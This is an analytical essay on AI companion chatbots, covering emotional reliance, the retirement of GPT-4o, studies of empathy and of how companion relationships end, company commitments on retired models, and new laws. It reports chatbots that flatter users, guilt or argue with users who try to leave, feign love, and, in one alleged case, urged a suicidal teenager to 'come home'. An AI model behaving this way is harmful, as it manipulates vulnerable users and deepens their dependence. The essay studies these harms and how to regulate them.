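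Replacing GPT-4o did not by itself solve the problem of emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* reports that the mid-August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 on a test of emotional reliance and the early October version scored 0.976, where higher is better. The test was new, and OpenAI warns that its error rates do not represent ordinary use. The improvement still suggests that retraining a model can change this behavior within weeks, without a new product name.

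Many users said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this with 14 scripted conversations about matters such as grief, panic attacks, self-harm and romantic attachment to a chatbot. The study ran every script five times on each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an automated grader scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

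| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant. The newer models recognized crises better but were more willing to give advice that should come from a professional. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 early on, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman consider this result the most critical for safety.

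This is weak evidence that users were wrong about the change. The grader was a language model run by the first author's company, and no human raters checked it. Every empathy average was close to 9, so the scale may also have been too coarse to pick up differences that users notice. The scripts had none of the shared history that people missed. Keeman and Keeman also tested the small GPT-5-mini, not the larger GPT-5 models that paying users were moving to. They suggest that GPT-4o's less consistent replies produced occasional moments of unusual warmth that people remembered. That is possible, but o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and users mounted no comparable campaign for it.

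The results are more useful for the conflict between continuity and safety, because they suggest that a company can make a model better at detecting danger without making it measurably colder. A company could therefore keep a companion's name, memories and general manner while changing how it responds in a crisis. Dependence is harder to separate from personality. Warmth increased attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, and Chang and colleagues warn that longer memory may do the same. If a user's attachment is itself harmful, keeping the companion the same allows that harm to continue.

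OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o in August 2025 helped people who needed time, but it also let those who wanted the model most keep using it, even though OpenAI considered it harmful to some users. A temporary return with a fixed end date would have been easier to defend than an open-ended promise that the company broke three months later.

### Designing an ending

Poonsiriwong and colleagues start from the view that many of these relationships will end and that companies should plan for it. They study discontinuation, meaning any event that ends or seriously alters a person's connection with an AI companion, including the user's own decision to stop. They gathered 307,717 analyzable posts from five Reddit communities, about 84% of them from the Character.AI forum. A language model flagged 86,551 as possibly relevant, and the researchers closely analyzed about 800. The 86,551 figure is a poor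 guide to how common such endings are, because human readers rejected 27 of the 68 posts the model flagged in a test sample.

They found that people's reactions depended heavily on whether the loss seemed final. Those who thought they could still get the companion back often tried one fix after another. One person kept loading old conversations and letters into a chatbot, knowing the companion would "glitch, and die again", and called the cycle an addiction. People who believed the companion was gone were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. Those who spoke of the companion as a person, with a name and a pronoun, tended to express the most intense grief.

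People who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find closure more easily, even when it hurt. One user credited a companion with helping them realize they were transgender, and left to live more fully offline. But people who choose to leave may already be more ready to do so, and each post captures only one moment, so the study cannot show that giving people control over the ending would make closure easier.

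If the finding about finality is right, companies have a reason to avoid vague promises of continuity. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o after a few days of protest, users saw that they could reverse a retirement, which may have encouraged some to keep fighting and hoping. A clear final date might be kinder than repeated extensions, although nobody has tested this.

From these findings and research on grief, the authors derive four design principles:

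- Give people a clear ending, so that they are not left unsure whether the companion still exists.
- Make room for both mourning and moving on.
- Present role-play as practice for human relationships and mark it clearly as fiction.
- Direct people toward friends and family.

One prototype shows the companion as a small cloud because clouds form and disappear. After a user has reached out to a friend despite social anxiety, the app invites them to consider ending their connection with the companion. The cloud explains that what they practiced will stay with them. The user and the cloud share a goodbye ritual, and a final screen lists the conversations the user started and the friendships they kept up.

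None of the prototypes has been tested with users. The cloud could easily upset users, since some people in the paper's data were distressed when a companion seemed to break up with them. An app that leaves when a user makes progress might also discourage people from reporting it. The paper acknowledges that some users have no accepting community to move on to. The design would suit a new product that people know is temporary better than a chatbot that someone has considered their spouse for a year.

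"My Boyfriend is AI" recommends that companies assess the psychological effects of a change before making it, run the old and new models side by side for a while, and let the companion mention the coming change in conversation. It also recommends letting people export records of the relationship in open formats, which would help both users who want to rebuild a companion elsewhere and those who only want something to remember it by.

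### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have made quite different commitments about retired models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 15 days for GPT-4o in ChatGPT; "advance notice" of unstated length for developers | At least 60 days for public models on its developer platform |
| Access after retirement | Limited transition period for enterprise and education customers | Claude Opus 3 stays available to paying subscribers, with no such promise for other models |
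| Model weights | No commitment in its GPT-4o retirement notices | Preserved for at least as long as the company exists |
| Help with switching | Old conversations continue on a newer model; users can adjust its warmth and tone | A trial support page for people changing models |

OpenAI gave organizations more time with GPT-4o than it gave individuals. Business, enterprise and education customers could use the model inside custom chatbots until April 3, seven weeks after other users lost it (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Enterprise and education customers can also switch on some older models for a limited time (OpenAI, *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*). Companies adapting their software clearly need extra time, and so does a person who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

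Anthropic states its notice period for retiring models in *Model deprecations*, and its recent retirements have met it, usually by only a day or two. The promise covers developers, who receive emails about upcoming retirements, but does not clearly extend to people who use the Claude app. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* lists the loss to users who value a particular model as one reason for preserving weights, alongside safety, research and the models' possible welfare.

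Preserved weights help a user only if the company also runs the model. Anthropic says that the cost of doing so rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it offers. It still kept Claude Opus 3 available after retiring it in January 2026, partly because many users loved its character, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Other companies can also keep a well-liked old model available, but OpenAI would have to weigh doing so for GPT-4o against the harms it saw. Anthropic's promises also cover few of the people in the MIT study, where only 3.5% of posts mentioned Claude.

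None of these notices explains how users can export their conversations or a companion's saved memories. This is probably the easiest omission to fix, since the company would not have to keep an old model running.

### When the company closes or is sold

A company's promise offers users little protection if the company fails. When Soulmate closed, some users grieved for their companions as dead, while those who saw their companions as something they could move tried to recreate them on another service, according to research by Jaime Banks that Lai summarizes. Exported records would most help the users who try to rebuild.

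If a company sells its chatbot service instead of closing it, the companions could keep running. But the new owner could change the model, the prices or the rules. Keeping a companion recognizable could also mean giving its chat records, which may include things users have told nobody else, to a company they did not choose. Before the sale, users should be able to download their conversations and then decide whether the buyer gets a copy.

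## How can the law protect users without stigmatizing them?

A law can forbid specific conduct, such as making people feel guilty for ending a conversation. It can also forbid a feature, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings, or restrict who may use the product. Pataranutaporn and colleagues prefer rules that forbid conduct, such as deliberately creating dependence, but leave adults free to have a relationship with a chatbot.

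Members of the same lab emphasized different approaches on the May 2026 podcast. Albrecht expected trial and error, while Pataranutaporn and Pfister wanted "nutrition labels". Labels let people choose for themselves, but they do little for someone who is already attached to an AI companion.

Rules about conduct put the burden on the company, so the user does not have to prove anything, sit through a warning or explain the relationship to anyone. States can also pursue some harmful conduct without a law specific to AI companions. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults, according to the Associated Press report *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

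The word "deliberately" is the weak point in the study's wording. Flattery can emerge from training without anyone intending it, and a regulator who must prove intent would need internal documents. A rule that describes what the chatbot does is easier to enforce, because anyone can test an app's behavior from outside, as De Freitas and colleagues did when they checked whether apps argue with users who have said goodbye.

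### The case for banning simulated relationships

Users can become dependent on a companion chatbot through messages that are each harmless. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child and promises always to be there. A rule against manipulative messages might not cover any of these, yet after some months the child may rely on the chatbot instead of people. If the harm comes from the simulated relationship, the law has to restrict how chatbots simulate relationships, rather than only individual messages.

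This argument is strongest for children, who have less experience of relationships to compare with what the chatbot offers. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, reports on a June 2026 survey of 970 French people aged 11 to 17. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. The subgroup is small, and confiding in a chatbot doesn't mean depending on it, but the result shows that the question already arises early in secondary school.

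Megan Garcia sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. According to a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, she alleges that the company used addictive design to draw him in and that the bot urged him to "come home" moments before his death. When California passed the companion chatbot law that Padilla wrote, Garcia welcomed its protection for any "child or vulnerable individual". Adults can be vulnerable too, so her argument is not limited to minors.

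New York has gone furthest in this direction. On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bars twelve "unsafe" features for minors starting January 1, 2027. The advocacy group Common Sense Media backed the law, and its chief executive, Jim Steyer, called it the country's strongest AI safety bill for children. In its fact sheet, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), the group objects to simulated companionship itself, including through personification and emotional engagement.

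Some items on the list are hard to defend in any product for children, such as encouraging secrecy or promoting self-harm. Others describe how chatbots normally talk. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), a chatbot may not flatter a minor, offer personal opinions, imply a personal relationship or ask unsolicited questions about the minor's feelings. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined. A company would have to guess whether telling a 15-year-old that an essay is excellent counts as flattery. Current models would also have to change a lot, judging by how often they flattered users in the ImpactBench tests.

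New York's rule on chatbot memory could do harm. It bars a chatbot from using what a minor disclosed about health, wellbeing or personal matters in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. Roeingh points out that a chatbot needs that information if a child mentioned suicidal thoughts the previous evening. New York's text has no exception for safety, though the European Union's proposal does.

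### What the laws cover

On October 13, 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, the bill that the MIT researchers had in mind, but it does little of what they recommended. The law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), requires notices, a procedure for responding to suicidal users and, from July 2027, annual reports on crisis referrals. It does not forbid companies to create dependence or manipulate users. CalMatters (2025) reported that Newsom did not sign AB 1064, a stricter bill that child advocates thought would protect children better.

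California has since moved toward closer supervision. Levy reports that Newsom signed legislation in September 2026 requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children and undergo independent audits. Lawmakers also passed SB 1119, a children's safety bill, that summer. LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026) records that the bill amends the section of SB 243 that contains the notices and reminders. The table describes SB 243 as it was originally enacted in 2025.

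| Measure | What it targets | Does it cover adults? | Does it reach general-purpose chatbots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (2025 text) | Conduct: notices and crisis procedures | Yes, with extra duties toward known minors | Yes, if they can meet social needs and sustain a relationship |
| New York S9051-B | Mostly features, with some harmful conduct | Only by requiring an age check before they get the features | Yes |
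| EU KIDS Act (proposal) | Features likely to create emotional dependence, and memory | No | Yes, if minors can use them |
| China's draft rules (December 2025) | Conduct and design aims, with limits on access for minors | Yes | Only where they simulate a human personality and emotional interaction |

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on September 17, 2026. Four months earlier, Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, noted that the EU had no legal framework specific to AI companions. Article 14 of the proposal would require companies to avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations. Companies would also have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are very small, keep monitoring them afterward.

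The proposal allows emotional engagement that stops short of dependence. This makes it narrower than New York's list but harder to apply, because a company has to predict which attachments will become harmful. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 does not expressly address model training, which produces much agreeable, humanlike behavior.

European lawmakers have also considered restricting access. In *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*, the European Parliament reports that its members proposed barring children under 16 from AI companions unless their parents agree. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* would set an age limit only for social media and video-sharing accounts, which children under 15 could not open on their own.

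China's draft comes closest to what "My Boyfriend is AI" recommends. It would forbid companies from designing services to replace human contact or induce dependence, and require them to let users leave easily. These rules would protect adults too. But the draft would also require a guardian's consent before a minor could use a service for emotional companionship, so it would restrict access as well as company conduct.

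According to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), twelve US states had companion chatbot laws by September 2026. All twelve require disclosure that the chatbot is AI and a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and ten add duties toward minors. The duties to prevent emotional manipulation and dependence generally apply only to minors. These laws therefore offer little to an American adult whose companion pleads with them not to leave, beyond a notice that it is not human.

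Because ChatGPT dominates the study's sample, a law limited to apps sold for companionship would miss most of the relationships in it. The four measures in the table avoid this problem to varying degrees, but narrower wording could bring it back. *Intimate functionality*, published in Tech Policy Press, warns that an age limit tied to features "specifically designed" for sexual interaction would leave out ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, even though people build companions on them.

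Broad definitions also have drawbacks. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* opposed an earlier version of New York's bill because it would cover educational and research tools and, in the lobby group's view, effectively shut minors out of them. The signed version exempts customer service and technical assistance bots only if they cannot discuss anything else. A homework tutor that can also talk about a bad day at school is probably covered, though its maker could comply by changing how it talks.

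"My Boyfriend is AI" warns that blanket restrictions would remove therapeutic benefits, but its sample included only adults. Its data therefore cannot show whether a 13-year-old would lose anything valuable, or be safer, if a chatbot stopped acting like a girlfriend.

### Adults who do not want protection

Many members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI would object to being protected. One wrote, "I'm a full grown man and I'm retired", and added that he could do as he pleased. Another, who had felt panic at the thought of losing a companion, conceded that this might be emotional dependency but did not care. These users have understood the warning and rejected it. The law lets adults stay in unhappy marriages and spend their savings on hobbies, and these users see no reason for it to be stricter about a chatbot.

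These users also experience the removal of a feature as a loss. One member, who wears rings for two AI partners, described shedding "real tears" over OpenAI's wish that its models not feign love or invent backstories. The member knew that the love was role-play and wanted it to continue, though a regulator would consider a chatbot that professes love to be deceiving the user.

Even rules on a chatbot's conduct can override a user's choice. Someone might want a jealous partner who sulks at every goodbye, and a ban on such replies would prevent that. A reasonable compromise is to forbid them by default but let adults ask for them, with an easy way to switch them off. This would still stop companies from using guilt on people who never asked for it, and no one would have to decide whether loving a chatbot is healthy.

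New York's age check is harder to reconcile with the authors' wish to respect adults. Until the attorney general issues detailed rules, a company cannot just take a user's word that they are an adult. An adult who skips the check gets the child's version, in which the companion cannot say it loves them or remember last night's argument. Someone who has told nobody about the relationship may not want to prove their age to an AI company. The law reduces this exposure by requiring companies to offer at least one method that either works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and to delete the information afterward in most cases.

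### What is known about stigma

Members of the forum hide these relationships, and ridicule hurts them. One said they couldn't mention their companion to colleagues, family or friends, and that the secrecy "makes me feel distant from my own life at times". A stranger asked another member whether they were "mentally insane" for wanting to marry a robot. That member laughed and turned the message into a celebratory picture, but according to a different post, harassment was driving people out of this forum and similar ones.

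The posts do not show how common concealment is. About 0.7% describe hiding an AI companion from a human partner, while 4.1% describe a partner who knows, but people who have told someone may have more to write about. The forum also attracts people seeking acceptance, so it probably overrepresents those who failed to find it elsewhere.

This evidence does not establish that stigma makes dependence worse. The claim is plausible, because someone who expects mockery from friends may confide more in the chatbot. The member who wrote about harassment made this argument, saying that bullying isolated people does not make them less isolated. But heavy users could also withdraw first and attract criticism because of it, or loneliness could cause both the dependence and the stigma. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after they tell others about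 their chatbot use.

The claim that stigma keeps people from seeking help has a similar gap. Some members say therapists helped them less than their companions did, which is a different reason for not seeking help. Disapproval may also discourage a few people from forming attachments that would have harmed them. Lawmakers still have good reason to avoid ridicule, since it hurts people whether or not it increases dependence, but they should be more careful about promising that reducing stigma will reduce dependence.

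One small finding suggests that hostility can draw people further into the community. About 1.9% of posts say the writer found the forum through another Reddit community, often from a post mocking the forum. One person arrived from a hateful post on r/ChatGPT and was relieved to find "people like me".

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Mandatory reminders can backfire on the people they are meant to help. Under SB 243 as enacted, a company must tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise believe it was human. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) describes New York's earlier companion law as similar in its transparency and safety provisions,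 but that law requires repeated notices for adults as well.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo questioned this approach in February 2026. People who seek out a chatbot for company generally know what it is, so they learn little from a reminder. A reminder may also make an isolated person feel more strongly that no human is there for them. Their article is an opinion paper that calls for research, and they did not test whether reminders cause this harm.

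Posts from the MIT study illustrate both possibilities. One user wrote that "everything felt cheap" whenever a glitch in the text exposed the companion as a machine. Another regularly asked a companion named Wren about the code behind its answers, and said that this openness kept them grounded and made their feelings stronger. The first post supports the worry about distress, while the second suggests that a reminder might fail in a different way, by leaving attachment unchanged or even deepening it.

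The reply is that people have a right not to be deceived, even if few are. The classifier labeled only 1.3% of posts as treating an AI as fully human, but 4.6% as showing confusion about reality. Both figures are small enough to be unreliable, and children and people in a mental health crisis may be easier to mislead than the forum's members. A clear statement at the start that they are talking to an AI could matter a great deal to them.

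A single disclosure meets this concern better than a repeated one. Someone who has been told that the companion is software probably still remembers three hours later. The repeated notice is meant to interrupt long sessions, and a company could do that by suggesting a break without repeating that the companion is not human. A notice sent every three hours could also appear while a user is describing suicidal thoughts. A trial could randomly assign people to no reminders, break reminders or reminders that the chatbot is not human, and measure distress as well as time spent. Until someone runs one, lawmakers have better grounds for requiring disclosure at the start than for requiring it repeatedly.

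### Can the forum's rules guide lawmakers?

The forum takes nearly the opposite approach to the same subject. Its moderators ban debates about whether AI is sentient because such debates derail a community meant for support. Members can discuss how their companions work, as the post about Wren shows, but they do not have to defend the relationship each time they write. This rule may be sensible for a support group, but it gives lawmakers little guidance on what a company should tell a customer.

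Pataranutaporn and colleagues see the forum's rules as evidence that users can set protective boundaries. Protective rules include bans on underage members and on AI personas depicted as minors, and a request that people report conflicts instead of escalating them. Moderators have also objected to outsiders approaching members without permission.

But these rules only govern how members treat one another and what they post. Moderators cannot see the private conversations in which a chatbot might manipulate someone, and they have no power over OpenAI or Replika. They also answer to people who joined because they value these relationships, so a user who wants to quit may need advice that the forum is poorly placed to give. Most people who use AI companions will never join such a forum.

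User communities could contribute more as witnesses, because members quickly notice changes in a companion. New York's law requires the attorney general to run a website for complaints, and investigators could use reports from forums to decide which products to test. California's law lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so users there can act without waiting for the state. Users can complain or sue without accepting that the whole relationship was a mistake, and their communities don't have to write regulations.

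User education could also help without singling anyone out, if it reaches everyone who uses chatbots. A course aimed at people looking for a companion would miss those who became attached by accident. On education, SB 243 requires only a statement that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Parents need more than that. In the French survey, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, compared with 26% according to parents.
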